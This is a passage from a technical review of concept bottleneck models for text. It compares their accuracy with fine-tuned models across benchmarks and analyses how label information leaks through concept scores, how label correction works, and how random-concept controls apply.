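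Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, studied how many questions are enough and how specific they should be. They divided a large collection of texts into 40 clusters, then split each cluster into five, and did this twice more. At each level, a language model wrote questions to distinguish the clusters, so finer levels had more questions and more specific ones. Small trained heads answered the questions, as in MBQA.

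They tested the answers on three tasks: judging how similar two sentences are, grouping texts by subject, and finding the passage that matches a query. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better. The last row gives the results for the encoder's own vectors, which are what the heads use to answer the questions:

| Questions | Similarity | Grouping | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, at most 400 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
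| Level 2, 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| Level 3, 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| Level 4, 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| None (encoder's vectors) | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |

Cutting the list from 13,914 questions to 3,462 lowers the similarity score by only half a point but the search score by more than four points. Sun, Huang and colleagues found that about 3,000 questions were enough when measuring similarity, but that may be too few for search. Finding one passage among many can depend on a name or a detail that few questions cover. Even the longest list scores little more than half as much on search as the encoder's own vectors, so converting the vectors into yes/no answers loses much of the information that search needs.

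Oda and colleagues also trained the heads on less data, using 100 labelled texts per question instead of 1,000. Their longest list of questions still scored slightly higher on similarity than the original MBQA, at 79.3 against 77.6. That list also had more questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using fewer labels, but it suggests that a designer may be able to spend less than $31.

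For a fair comparison with the broad questions, the specific ones were randomly sampled so that both lists had the same length. On sentence similarity, broad questions tended to do better when the threshold for answering yes was high, especially when the lists were short. With a low threshold there was little difference. At a high threshold, the answer to a specific question is nearly always no, which reveals little about the text. A question answered yes for 1% of texts provides at most 0.06 nats of information, compared with up to 0.69 for one answered yes for half of them. Broad questions are therefore the better starting point when the list has to be short.

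The hierarchy can also shorten the explanation a reader sees. Oda and colleagues match each specific question to a broader one from the level above and show only the broader question. The system still has to answer every specific question, so this saves reading but not computation. It can also introduce errors. For many pairs of levels, a language model judged that a "yes" to the specific question implied a "yes" to the broader one in more than 67% of cases, which leaves up to a third where it may not. In one of their examples, "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" replaces a question about whether the information relates to health or medical conditions. An article on health insurance could fit the original question but not its replacement.

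The number of concepts can also vary from one text to the next. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses an opaque model as a guide to build its list one concept at a time, adding the one that best explains where the bottleneck still fails. During training, the method cuts the list off at different points so that the bottleneck learns to predict from the first few concepts alone. It can then stop early on easy inputs and use more concepts on hard ones. Its accuracy stayed close to the opaque model's on six image datasets and two text datasets. Stopping early would reduce the number of questions if a language model answered a separate one for each concept, but it would mainly shorten the explanation if an annotator computed all the scores in one pass.

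## How far do concept bottleneck classifiers fall behind fine-tuned models?

Concept bottlenecks usually come within about five percentage points of a fine-tuned model when they sort reviews by sentiment or news by topic, and the best come within one. On patents, fake news and fine-grained emotions, the gap has been between 6 and 20 points. Results are scarce, and *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that only a few concept bottleneck methods deal with text.

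The table lists results in order of publication. TBM is the Text Bottleneck Model of Ludan and colleagues, C3M is the method of Tan and colleagues, CB-LLM is the method of Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, and GCA is the design in *Gated Concept Adapters*. Figures are accuracies in percent unless marked F1. The opaque baseline is the same model fine-tuned without a bottleneck, except for TBM, where it is a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. A negative gap means the bottleneck model scored higher.

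| Method | Model | Dataset | Concepts | Bottleneck | Opaque baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBM | GPT-4 | Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | up to 30 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| TBM | GPT-4 | Amazon (product reviews) | up to 30 | 97.2 | 96.4 | −0.8 |
| TBM | GPT-4 | Poem Sentiment | up to 30 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 2.0 |
| TBM | GPT-4 | SNLI (inference) | up to 30 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 0.0 |
| TBM | GPT-4 | AG News (topics) | up to 30 | 86.0 | 90.4 | 4.4 |
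| TBM | GPT-4 | SciCite (reasons for citing) | up to 30 | 72.4 | 76.4 | 4.0 |
| TBM | GPT-4 | Partisan news | up to 30 | 80.4 | 85.2 | 4.8 |
| TBM | GPT-4 | Patents | up to 30 | 46.4 | 60.4 | 14.0 |
| TBM | GPT-4 | Fake news | up to 30 | 75.5 | 95.0 | 19.5 |
| C3M | GPT-2 | CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 4 + generated | 65.54 | 67.26 | 1.72 |
| C3M | BERT | CEBaB | 4 + generated | 70.58 | 71.81 | 1.23 |
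| C3M | RoBERTa | CEBaB | 4 + generated | 72.88 | 73.12 | 0.24 |
| C3M | GPT-2 | IMDB (film reviews) | 4 + generated | 97.89 | 97.64 | −0.25 |
| C3M | BERT | IMDB | 4 + generated | 98.18 | 98.89 | 0.71 |
| C3M | RoBERTa | IMDB | 4 + generated | 99.69 | 99.13 | −0.56 |
| CB-LLM, uncorrected | RoBERTa | SST2 (film reviews) | 208 | 90.12 | 94.62 | 4.50 |
| CB-LLM, uncorrected | RoBERTa | Yelp (business reviews) | 248 | 93.12 | 97.78 | 4.66 |
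| CB-LLM, uncorrected | RoBERTa | AG News | 216 | 90.09 | 95.08 | 4.99 |
| CB-LLM, uncorrected | RoBERTa | DBpedia (encyclopedia) | 476 | 98.31 | 99.17 | 0.86 |
| CB-LLM, corrected | RoBERTa | SST2 | 208 | 94.07 | 94.62 | 0.55 |
| CB-LLM, corrected | RoBERTa | Yelp | 248 | 98.06 | 97.78 | −0.28 |
| CB-LLM, corrected | RoBERTa | AG News | 216 | 94.53 | 95.08 | 0.55 |
| CB-LLM, corrected | RoBERTa | DBpedia | 476 | 99.28 | 99.17 | −0.11 |
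| Stand-in for TBM and C3M | RoBERTa | SST2 | 208 | 92.70 | 94.62 | 1.92 |
| Stand-in for TBM and C3M | RoBERTa | Yelp | 248 | 95.34 | 97.78 | 2.44 |
| Stand-in for TBM and C3M | RoBERTa | AG News | 216 | 89.72 | 95.08 | 5.36 |
| Stand-in for TBM and C3M | RoBERTa | DBpedia | 476 | 98.43 | 99.17 | 0.74 |
| GCA | RoBERTa | AG News | learned | 94.41 | 94.84 | 0.43 |
| GCA | RoBERTa | GoEmotions (28 emotions) | learned | 45.87 (macro-F1) | 52.30 | 6.43 |
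| GCA, encoder fine-tuned first | RoBERTa | GoEmotions | learned | 50.90 (macro-F1) | 52.30 | 1.40 |
| GCA | ModernBERT | Toxic comments | learned | 70.78 (F1) | 71.56 | 0.78 |
| GCA | Qwen | Missing verb | 768, learned | 50.77 | 52.71 | 1.94 |

### The first text bottlenecks, on small samples

In 2023, Ludan and colleagues tested their models on 12 datasets, usually with 250 texts for training and 250 for testing, because GPT-4 queries were expensive. Across the nine classification datasets in the table, the bottleneck averaged 79.5% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for BERT, 75.4% for the stronger encoder DeBERTa, 79.0% for GPT-4 with up to ten labelled examples in its prompt, and 84.9% for fine-tuned GPT-3.5.

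The lead over BERT is weak evidence for the bottleneck, because GPT-4 supplied the concept scores. In SNLI, for example, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT learned little about this from 250 examples and was right only 48% of the time. The bottleneck reached 86.4%, and GPT-4 reached 86.8% when asked for the label directly.

Prompted GPT-4 is the fairer comparison, although it was given ten labelled examples and the bottleneck was given 250. Their near tie also depends on one dataset, the sentiment of poetry, where GPT-4 scored 62.8% and the bottleneck 80.0%, perhaps because ten examples were too few to show how that dataset's annotators used the labels. On the other eight datasets, GPT-4 leads by 81.0% to 79.5%. Ludan and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-4, which would have been the closest match. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 beat the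 bottleneck by more than five points, even though it is an older and weaker model.

An accuracy measured on 250 test texts has a standard error of two or three points. The individual gaps of 4 to 5 points on AG News, SciCite and partisan news are therefore uncertain, although all three are in the same direction. The gaps on patents and fake news are much too large to be due to chance.

On the remaining three datasets, the models predicted a number, such as a restaurant's star rating, and Ludan and colleagues measured the mean squared error. They report that the bottleneck fell short by 8.7% on average and conclude that the trade-off is minimal for sentiment. The percentage appears to be a mistake, because 0.087 is the average absolute difference between the bottleneck's error and that of the best model on each dataset. The bottleneck's error was 35% higher than the best model's on CEBaB,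 17% higher on Yelp and 9% higher on hate speech.

Tan and colleagues worked with much smaller models. Their method, C3M, starts from reviews with human concept labels (only 100 reviews for IMDB), and ChatGPT then suggests more concepts and labels more reviews. Because some of ChatGPT's labels are wrong, C3M uses MixUp, which trains the model on blends of two examples to reduce the influence of any single label. The resulting bottlenecks came within two points of their baselines on CEBaB, and two of the three in the table slightly beat their baselines on IMDB.

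These comparisons favour the bottleneck in one respect, because it was trained on concept labels, such as whether a review praises the service, while the baseline was trained only on the final ratings. The extra labels can help a weak model a lot. An LSTM, a kind of network that predates BERT, rose from 40.6% to 56.5% on CEBaB when it had to predict ratings through the human-labelled concepts. A fairer baseline would also learn to predict the concepts, but would not have to base its final answer on them.

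Few later papers have worked with so few examples. Zheng and colleagues did, but a handful of examples is not enough to train a concept layer, so they dropped the trained layer and predicted only from the similarity between texts and concepts.

### Full-size datasets

Sun and colleagues used datasets of up to 560,000 training texts. Without label correction, their bottleneck trailed the fine-tuned RoBERTa by 4.5 to 5 points on three datasets and by 0.86 on DBpedia. The correction sets a concept's score on a training text to zero if ChatGPT had listed the concept for a class other than the text's own. With it, the bottleneck scored within 0.6 points of RoBERTa on all four datasets. But because the correction uses class labels to change the concept scores, the uncorrected results are better evidence of how much information the named concepts carry.

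The remaining gaps are too small to interpret. SST2's standard test set has 1,821 sentences, so a gap of 0.55 points is ten sentences. On AG News, the same gap is 42 of 7,600 articles. *Gated Concept Adapters* reports an average of 94.84% for RoBERTa on AG News over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.23. The corrected bottleneck's gap shrinks from 0.55 to 0.31 points when measured against that baseline.

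The rows marked "stand-in" show results for Sun and colleagues' imitation of TBM and C3M, a bottleneck they trained on Llama's concept labels for 1,000 texts per dataset. TBM itself uses GPT-4 to answer its questions about every new text, and C3M adds human labels and MixUp, so the stand-in's accuracy doesn't measure the accuracy of either method. Replacing RoBERTa with GPT-2 lowered the stand-in's accuracy on SST2 from 92.70% to 75.18%, but lowered the fine-tuned baseline's only from 94.62% to 91.54%. Llama wrote the concept labels in both cases, so the most likely explanation is that GPT-2 could not learn 208 concepts from 1,000 short texts.

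### Why these benchmarks understate the gap

A gap of 0.86 points on DBpedia sounds negligible, but the fine-tuned model makes so few mistakes there that the uncorrected bottleneck makes twice as many. Measured in errors, DBpedia looks much like the other datasets:

| Dataset | Fine-tuned RoBERTa, errors | Uncorrected bottleneck, errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 5.38% | 9.88% | 1.8 |
| Yelp | 2.22% | 6.88% | 3.1 |
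| AG News | 4.92% | 9.91% | 2.0 |
| DBpedia | 0.83% | 1.69% | 2.0 |

Easy texts in a test set hide how far concept bottlenecks fall behind fine-tuned models. Suppose that 95% of the texts are so easy that both models get them right, and that on the other 5% the fine-tuned model is right 80% of the time and the bottleneck 50%. Their overall accuracies would be 99.0% and 97.5%, a gap of 1.5 points, although the gap on the harder texts is 30 points.

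Coarse labels also limit how much an incomplete concept list can increase the loss. The excess loss from missing concepts, I(Y;X|C), cannot exceed the uncertainty about the label, which is at most ln m nats for m classes. This limit is 0.69 nats for two classes, 1.39 for the four topics of AG News, 2.64 for the 14 classes of DBpedia, and 11.9 for next-token prediction by a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

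The concept lists also don't have to cover much on these datasets. Sun and colleagues asked ChatGPT for concepts class by class, so the AG News list includes "sports events and achievements", which nearly restates the label "Sports". Such a list will nearly always contain enough to tell sports from business, but it would be harder to write one that separates two similar classes of patent.

Finally, accuracy doesn't measure how confident a model is. On AG News, the bottleneck in *Gated Concept Adapters* was 0.43 points less accurate than RoBERTa, but its log loss was 18% higher, at 0.228 nats compared with 0.193. In the same comparison, however, a single run of the corrected CB-LLM had a lower log loss than RoBERTa, at 0.182 nats.

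### Emotions, toxic comments and missing verbs

*Gated Concept Adapters* tested a different design on harder tasks. The design attaches a small network, called an adapter, to each of several layers of a pretrained model. Each adapter turns its layer's internal vector for every token into a short list of concept activations, and a gate can scale each activation up or down depending on the token. The model pools the activations into one summary per layer and learns, for each label, how much weight to give each layer. The prediction depends only on these summaries, but the pretrained layers still pass their full vectors to one another, so the bottleneck applies only between the layers and the prediction.

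The model learns these concepts from the task instead of using a list chosen in advance, with additional loss terms that discourage overlap between concepts. Language models then name each concept from the phrases that activate it most. An accuracy gap in this design therefore can't come from someone forgetting to list a concept.

The bottleneck still trailed RoBERTa on GoEmotions, where each comment can have several of 28 emotion labels. Its macro-F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores, was 45.9, compared with 52.3 for RoBERTa. On micro-F1, which pools all the decisions so that common emotions count for more, the gap was 3.3 points instead of 6.4. Rare emotions account for most of the difference, though the figures for the rarest, such as grief and relief, are unreliable.

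The gap was smaller on toxic comments, at 0.8 points of F1 for the main toxicity label and 1.6 points of macro-F1 over six labels. The probability that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one was 97.3% for the baseline and 97.1% for the bottleneck. Here, too, the measure showed little difference between the models because both scored near its maximum.

In the last experiment, Qwen, an open language model, had to fill in a verb deleted from a sentence, choosing from its whole vocabulary. The bottleneck model's first guess was right 50.8% of the time, compared with 52.7% for a Qwen model fine-tuned the same way without concepts. With ten guesses, the gap grew from 1.9 to 5.9 points. The bottleneck model did slightly better on auxiliary verbs such as "is" and "have", where grammar narrows the choice, but 4.5 points worse on ordinary verbs. So the 768 learned concepts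 kept most of the information about what kind of word was missing, but lost some of the detail needed to identify the exact word.

Apart from this experiment, no result in the table involves more than 28 labels, and none of the experiments isolates the effect of document length. Only Ludan and colleagues compared their bottleneck with a prompted model, the June 2023 version of GPT-4. None of this work shows how a bottleneck would compare with a model from 2025 or 2026 that simply reads the text and names the class.

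### Missing concepts, wrong scores or a simple final layer?

Wrong concept scores have the best evidence against them, thanks to an experiment by Tan and colleagues. They trained RoBERTa on CEBaB, first with human concept labels only, then with additional reviews that ChatGPT had labelled, and then with MixUp to soften ChatGPT's mistakes:

| Training | Concept accuracy | Bottleneck | Opaque baseline | Gap |
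|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 96.1% | 71.0% | 71.4% | 0.4 |
| With ChatGPT's labels | 91.5% | 69.9% | 73.1% | 3.3 |
| With ChatGPT's labels and MixUp | 96.3% | 72.9% | 73.1% | 0.2 |

The additional reviews helped the baseline, which ignores concepts, but hurt the bottleneck. MixUp then closed nearly all of the gap. Some of that improvement may be unrelated to concepts, because MixUp can also help ordinary classifiers and the baseline was trained without it. But concept accuracy fell and recovered along with task accuracy, as expected if wrong concept scores caused the drop.

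Tan and colleagues also corrected concept scores by hand at test time. They set a concept's activation to a typical high value from the training data if the concept was really positive, and to a typical low value if it was negative. Accuracy rose substantially as they corrected more concepts, but fell when they set concepts to random values instead.

Wrong scores probably explain part of the 19.5-point gap on fake news too. Ludan and colleagues had crowd workers answer the same concept questions as GPT-4. For the median concept, GPT-4 gave the same answer as the workers 89% of the time on restaurant reviews and 55% of the time on fake news. For the fake news concept "Fact Checking", GPT-4 answered that texts could be fact-checked although it had no outside source to check them against. The 55% may somewhat understate agreement, since Ludan and colleagues recorded the human answer as "uncertain"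 whenever the workers had no clear majority.

Comparing the bottleneck with GPT-4 prompted directly for the label helps to separate the accuracy lost by using concepts from the limits of GPT-4's own knowledge. On fake news, prompted GPT-4 reached 84.2%, almost nine points more than the bottleneck built on its answers, so using concepts reduced accuracy there. On patents, it reached only 47.4%, one point more than the bottleneck. Most of the 14-point gap on patents therefore seems to reflect what GPT-3.5 learned about patent classes from 250 labelled texts. Better concepts could in principle have captured the same knowledge, but GPT-4 did not generate them.

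Feng and colleagues point out that a language model can review only a few misclassified texts at a time, and they consider the concepts it proposes from them far from optimal. A single concept can make a large difference. On Yelp, the error of Ludan and colleagues' system dropped sharply when it added "Customer Recommendation" but hardly changed when it added "Mention of Overpricing". However, asking whether a customer recommends a restaurant is nearly the same as asking how many stars they gave it.

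Several newer designs try to make the list of concepts more complete. Bhan and colleagues use a small language model to label concepts without human or large-model annotations, and keep adding concepts that are both important to the prediction and identifiable in the text. They claim a more complete set of concepts and more accurate detection than competing methods, which is different from claiming to match a fine-tuned model. Concept Layers, a 2025 method by Bidusa and Markovitch, inserts an interpretable layer into an existing language model. According to *Gated Concept Adapters*, it can choose the concepts using an ontology, an organised catalogue of concepts and their relations. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) addresses wrong scores instead. Its bottleneck for recognising hate speech uses plain adjectives as concepts, on the grounds that language models judge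 them well and people can easily check them.

The gap on GoEmotions has yet another cause. There, the researchers removed parts of the design one at a time, and the resulting macro-F1 scores were:

| Version | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned without a bottleneck | 52.3 |
| Concept adapters at several layers | 45.9 |
| The same, without the loss terms that shape the concepts | 45.1 |
| Concept adapter at the last layer only | 45.9 |
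| The same, without the loss terms | 46.3 |
| RoBERTa fine-tuned first, then frozen, then concept adapters | 50.9 |
| Pretrained RoBERTa frozen without fine-tuning, then concept adapters | 38.0 |

Making the concepts distinct from one another and spreading them over several layers barely reduced accuracy. Fine-tuning RoBERTa normally first and adding the concept adapters afterwards cut the gap from 6.4 points to 1.4. The concept summaries can evidently carry most of the information the task needs. Most of the loss seems to arise because the encoder learns the task less well when its only training signal passes back through the bottleneck. A designer who mainly wants to audit an existing classifier can avoid much of that loss by converting the finished model.

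The role of the simple final layer is the least certain. Ludan and colleagues suspect that it lowered their accuracy on fake news, because whether a claim is true can depend on when someone made it, and a linear layer can't capture that. They did not test this, although they could have done so at little extra cost by training a decision tree on the scores that GPT-4 had already produced. A decision tree can combine concepts in this way and is still readable.

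Sun and colleagues instead forced most of the final layer's weights to zero so that each prediction would use fewer concepts. With GPT-2, across four datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 points without label correction and by at most 0.02 points with it. The final layer was linear both with and without this change. *Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* argues that text bottlenecks are limited in what they can express, and that a non-linear final layer, though more flexible, leaves people unable to follow how the concepts led to the prediction.

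## When a bottleneck matches the fine-tuned model, do the concepts explain the match?

Not necessarily. The concepts may cover what the task needs, but the concept scores may also carry information that the concepts' names do not describe. This leakage makes the accuracy gap smaller than the named concepts alone would leave it. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

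I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C),

the amount that the scores Ĉ reveal about the label Y to someone who already knows whether each concept is present. A model computes its scores from the text, so they cannot reveal more than the text does. Leakage is therefore at most I(Y;X|C), the loss due to missing concepts, but it can hide all of that loss.

### A label hidden in two scores

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a classifier that has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so a model that received only yes or no for each concept would have to guess. Real-valued scores make the task easy. With invented numbers, and a prediction layer that gives fur a weight of 200 and tail a weight of −200:

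| Picture | Fur | Tail | Sum | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.95 | 0.93 | +4 | 98% |
| Dog | 0.93 | 0.95 | −4 | 2% |

A person reading the scores would correctly conclude that each animal almost certainly has fur and a tail. But the 0.02 difference between the scores identifies the animal, and neither concept's name describes that difference. A text classifier could likewise rely on a small difference between its scores for "good acting" and "beautiful images".

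Joint training encourages this trick, which lowers the total loss unless λ, the weight of the concept loss, is about 6,000 or more. If the encoder gave both concepts a score of 0.94, the concept loss would be 0.1238 nats per picture and the task loss would be 0.693. Scores of 0.95 and 0.93 raise the concept loss to 0.1239 but lower the task loss to 0.018.

Correcting a score can then make the prediction worse. If someone looking at the dog confirms that it has fur and sets the fur score to 1, the sum becomes 200 × (1 − 0.95) = 10, and the model predicts with near certainty that the dog is a cat.

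Leakage also occurs when the concept encoder never trains on the task's labels, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained an encoder to score handwritten digits on "is a 4" and "is a 5", using a dataset with no fours or fives, so the correct answer was always no. A second network then used the two scores to predict whether each digit was odd or even. If the scores carried no information about this, the network would have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. A real-valued score depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between yes and no, so it also carries some information about where the input lies relative to other inputs.

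In another experiment, on synthetic data with three concepts, Mahinpei and colleagues measured how much this can distort an accuracy gap:

| Input to the final predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct concept labels | 74.5% |
| Encoder's scores, squeezed between 0 and 1 | 89.5% |
| Encoder's scores, unrestricted | 95.9% |
| Original data, no concepts | 99.3% |

Comparing only the last two rows gives a gap of 3.4 points, but a model given only the concepts would fall short by almost 25 points. Squeezing the scores between 0 and 1 changed the apparent gap by more than six points without changing the concepts.

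### Automatic Concept Correction

Sun and colleagues' text classifiers nearly match fine-tuned RoBERTa only after the label correction, which they call Automatic Concept Correction. The correction keeps a concept's score on a training text if the score is positive and ChatGPT wrote the concept for the text's true class, and sets all other scores to zero.

Consider the review "The two leads are superb, but the plot never grips", which has the label "negative". With invented concepts and similarity scores, the correction does this:

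| Concept | Written for | Similarity score | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superb acting | positive reviews | 0.62 | 0 |
| Gripping plot | positive reviews | 0.55 | 0 |
| Dull plot | negative reviews | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Weak dialogue | negative reviews | −0.04 | 0 |

The embedding model wrongly gave "gripping plot" a high score because the review mentions the plot. The correction removes that error, but it also removes the correct score for "superb acting".

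In a positive review, only the first two concepts could have non-zero targets. Anyone who saw which targets were above zero could therefore name the class without knowing what the concepts meant.

RoBERTa and the concept layer learn to reproduce these targets. New texts come without labels, so the model must predict which class's concepts to activate, which is the classification task itself. The final layer then mostly adds up the scores for each class. A small accuracy gap between this model and the fine-tuned baseline therefore doesn't show that the named concepts carry enough information to predict the class. The accuracy comparison is still fair, because both models learn from the same labels and neither is given the test labels.

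The correction raised average accuracy by about 3.5 points with RoBERTa, closing roughly 95% of the average gap, and by about 2.5 points with GPT-2. Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to better concept scores. They argue that similarity scores don't always agree with human reasoning, and that the correction filters out the mistakes without querying a language model again.

They also asked crowd workers to judge the corrected model. The workers saw a concept's name with the texts that activated it most strongly, and rated how well they matched on a scale from 1 to 5. The comparison model was the stand-in for TBM and C3M:

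| Dataset | Corrected model | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 4.33 | 2.67 |
| AG News | 4.53 | 2.73 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia) | 4.13 | 2.13 |

When other workers compared the two models' explanations of a prediction, half of the answers favoured the corrected model.

These ratings don't measure what the correction contributed, because the workers never compared models with and without it. The stand-in also had a different annotator and far fewer labelled texts. On AG News, a model that recognised only the class could still get good ratings, because the texts that most activated "sports events and achievements" would be sports articles.

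However, the concept scores evidently contain more information than the class. On Yelp, the texts that most strongly activate "Good breakfast options" are all about breakfast, and a positive label alone could not have identified them. When Sun and colleagues removed the concept "Overpriced" from their Yelp model, 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of those reviews as strongly implying that something was overpriced. It would help to know the same figure for negative reviews in general, but if the score contained only the class, removing it would probably not have affected these reviews in particular.

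The correction did not fix the confusion between a topic and an opinion about it. On SST2, the texts that most activate the concept "Clever and unexpected humor" include a complaint that a film relies on knees in the crotch and spit in the eye for laughs.

The correction adds no new information except the class label. It can improve accuracy by removing false scores or simply by marking the class, and the published results do not separate these effects. Marking the class seems likely to account for most of the gain, since the targets reveal the class completely even when they misstate the concepts. A simple test would be to assign the concepts to classes at random and apply the same correction, which would spoil many correct scores but still mark the class. If accuracy rose by the same 3.5 points, the gain would have little to do with better concepts.

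### Yes or no instead of a number

A designer can reduce leakage by passing only yes or no to the prediction layer. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with meaningless concepts. Each concept was a random dividing plane through the space of possible images, and its value was the side on which an image fell. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones:

| Random concepts | Yes/no values | Real-valued scores |
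|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

With 100 concepts, using yes/no values lowered accuracy by 14 points. The model was still right 78% of the time, even though the concepts meant nothing, because many crude measurements together can distinguish images fairly well. Yes/no values therefore reduce leakage but don't eliminate it.

The effect was much smaller in the one direct comparison on text, where Benara and colleagues' distilled annotator predicted brain activity almost as well with yes/no answers as with probabilities. It learned only to copy a language model's answers, so its training did not reward encoding extra information about brain activity in the probabilities.

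Switching to yes/no scores can also lower accuracy for reasons other than removing leakage. Havasi and colleagues point out that such models usually predict each concept separately. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales, and the annotator gives each a probability of 50%. If the two concepts are treated as independent, there is a 25% chance that both are present and a 25% chance that both are absent, although neither can happen. A prediction layer that receives the probabilities can learn that the concepts exclude each other, but one that receives separate yes/no draws gets impossible combinations. Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts one after another, taking the earlier ones into account, and report that this makes the concepts more accurate and corrections more useful.

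They also propose measuring coverage directly, with a completeness score:

I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X).

The score is the share of the available information about the label that the concepts contain, from 0 for useless concepts to 1 for a complete list. In the earlier example, the concepts allow 90% accuracy and leave 0.325 nats of uncertainty. If the two labels are equally common, the full text provides 0.693 nats and the concepts provide 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368, so the score is 0.368 / 0.693, or 0.53. By this measure, a bottleneck with 90% accuracy has only about half of the available information about the label.

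### Random concepts and a limit on weights

Random concepts also serve as a control for named ones. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved that they can match an ordinary linear classifier if there are enough of them. Take an encoder that turns each input into a vector of d numbers, and let each of k concepts be a sum of those numbers with random weights. A linear layer on top of the concepts can then imitate any linear classifier w on the original vector, with an expected squared error of at most

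v × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖² for k < d,

where v is the largest variance of the vector in any direction. The error is zero once k reaches d, because d random sums are enough to recover all d original numbers. RoBERTa's vectors have 768 numbers, so 476 random concepts, as many as on the DBpedia list, would reduce the bound by 62%. The theorem does not apply exactly to Sun and colleagues' model, which sets negative scores to zero, but it shows why good accuracy with hundreds of concepts is weak evidence that their names matter.

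Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class in the final layer. If every DBpedia class uses all 476 concepts, the layer has 6,664 non-zero weights and an NEC of 476. At an NEC of 5, the layer has 70 non-zero weights.

They tested this on images. LF-CBM is an earlier method that learns concept scores from the similarity between images and words, much as Sun and colleagues' embedding model does for text. VLG-CBM learns from an object detector, which has to find the concept in a particular part of the image. The table gives accuracy in percent at an NEC of 5, followed by the average over six settings from 5 to 30:

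| Dataset | Random concepts | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 67.6 / 77.5 | 84.1 / 85.4 | 88.6 / 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 29.5 / 47.2 | 56.5 / 62.2 | 65.7 / 66.5 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 18.0 / 39.6 | 52.9 / 62.2 | 59.7 / 62.7 |
| CUB (bird species) | 25.4 / 40.1 | 31.4 / 52.7 | 60.4 / 66.0 |

Random concepts came close to the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the final layer could use enough of them. They fell far behind when the layer could use only five per class, so limiting the number of concepts makes it easier to tell meaningful concepts from meaningless ones.

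The limit works less well when the encoder already separates the classes. With a different encoder on the bird images, random concepts reached 68.9% at an NEC of 5, above LF-CBM's 53.5% and only about seven points below VLG-CBM's 75.8%. A fair control therefore has to use the same encoder as the model under test.

A small NEC also makes short explanations more accurate. Many systems show users only the five concepts that contributed most to a prediction. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each class, 49% of LF-CBM's bird predictions changed, compared with 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which was trained with that limit. A list of five concepts would therefore have left out others that affected many of LF-CBM's predictions.

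NEC counts weights per class, but a single prediction may depend on fewer or more concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses NCC, which multiplies each weight by the concept's activation and counts the concepts needed to account for most of a decision. With either measure set to 5, the paper's bird model could use 271 concepts under NCC and 253 under NEC, with broadly similar accuracy.

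On text, the closest evidence is Sun and colleagues' sparse final layer, which barely reduced GPT-2's accuracy after Automatic Concept Correction. This result is consistent with good concepts, but leakage would also produce it. If every concept written for sports articles also indicates that the article is about sports, the final layer needs only one of them. A limit on weights prevents a model from combining faint clues from many scores, but it doesn't stop the model from using a single score that encodes the class.

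*Gated Concept Adapters* tests its text models by deleting the concepts that most support a prediction and comparing the effect with deleting the same number at random. It treats a large difference as evidence that the model relies on those concepts, but warns that this does not prove each concept has a clean meaning. In the cat and dog example, deleting the fur score would change the prediction drastically, even though both animals have fur.

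### Keeping the leak but controlling it

All these restrictions make explanations more reliable, but most reduce accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this loss is often too large and that designers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. The 500 unnamed units in the earlier bird example, for instance, added almost 26 points.

A model with so many unnamed units might ignore the named concepts, so that correcting them would have no effect. Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss to prevent this. For each training example, the system overwrites the concept scores with their correct values, makes a second prediction and penalises the model if that prediction is wrong. The model can then use the named scores for the concepts they describe, but has to store any other information where a correction won't erase it. This loss would penalise the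 encoding in the cat and dog example, because overwriting both scores with 1 would erase the difference between them.

With this loss, correcting concepts improved the bird model's predictions. Its final layer also used the concepts much as a non-leaky model did. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts it weighted most for each species were also in the non-leaky model's top five. Two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5, while a leaky model trained without the loss shared only 2.0 with the non-leaky one.

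These figures compare only the largest weights, and the 500 unnamed units account for the extra accuracy. A reader would see nearly the same five concepts for both models, but the named concepts account for the whole prediction only in the non-leaky one. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions either when the concept list is incomplete. That is true if an explanation has to cover why the bird belongs to its species, but the non-leaky model still has the advantage if the explanation only has to cover why the model gave its answer.

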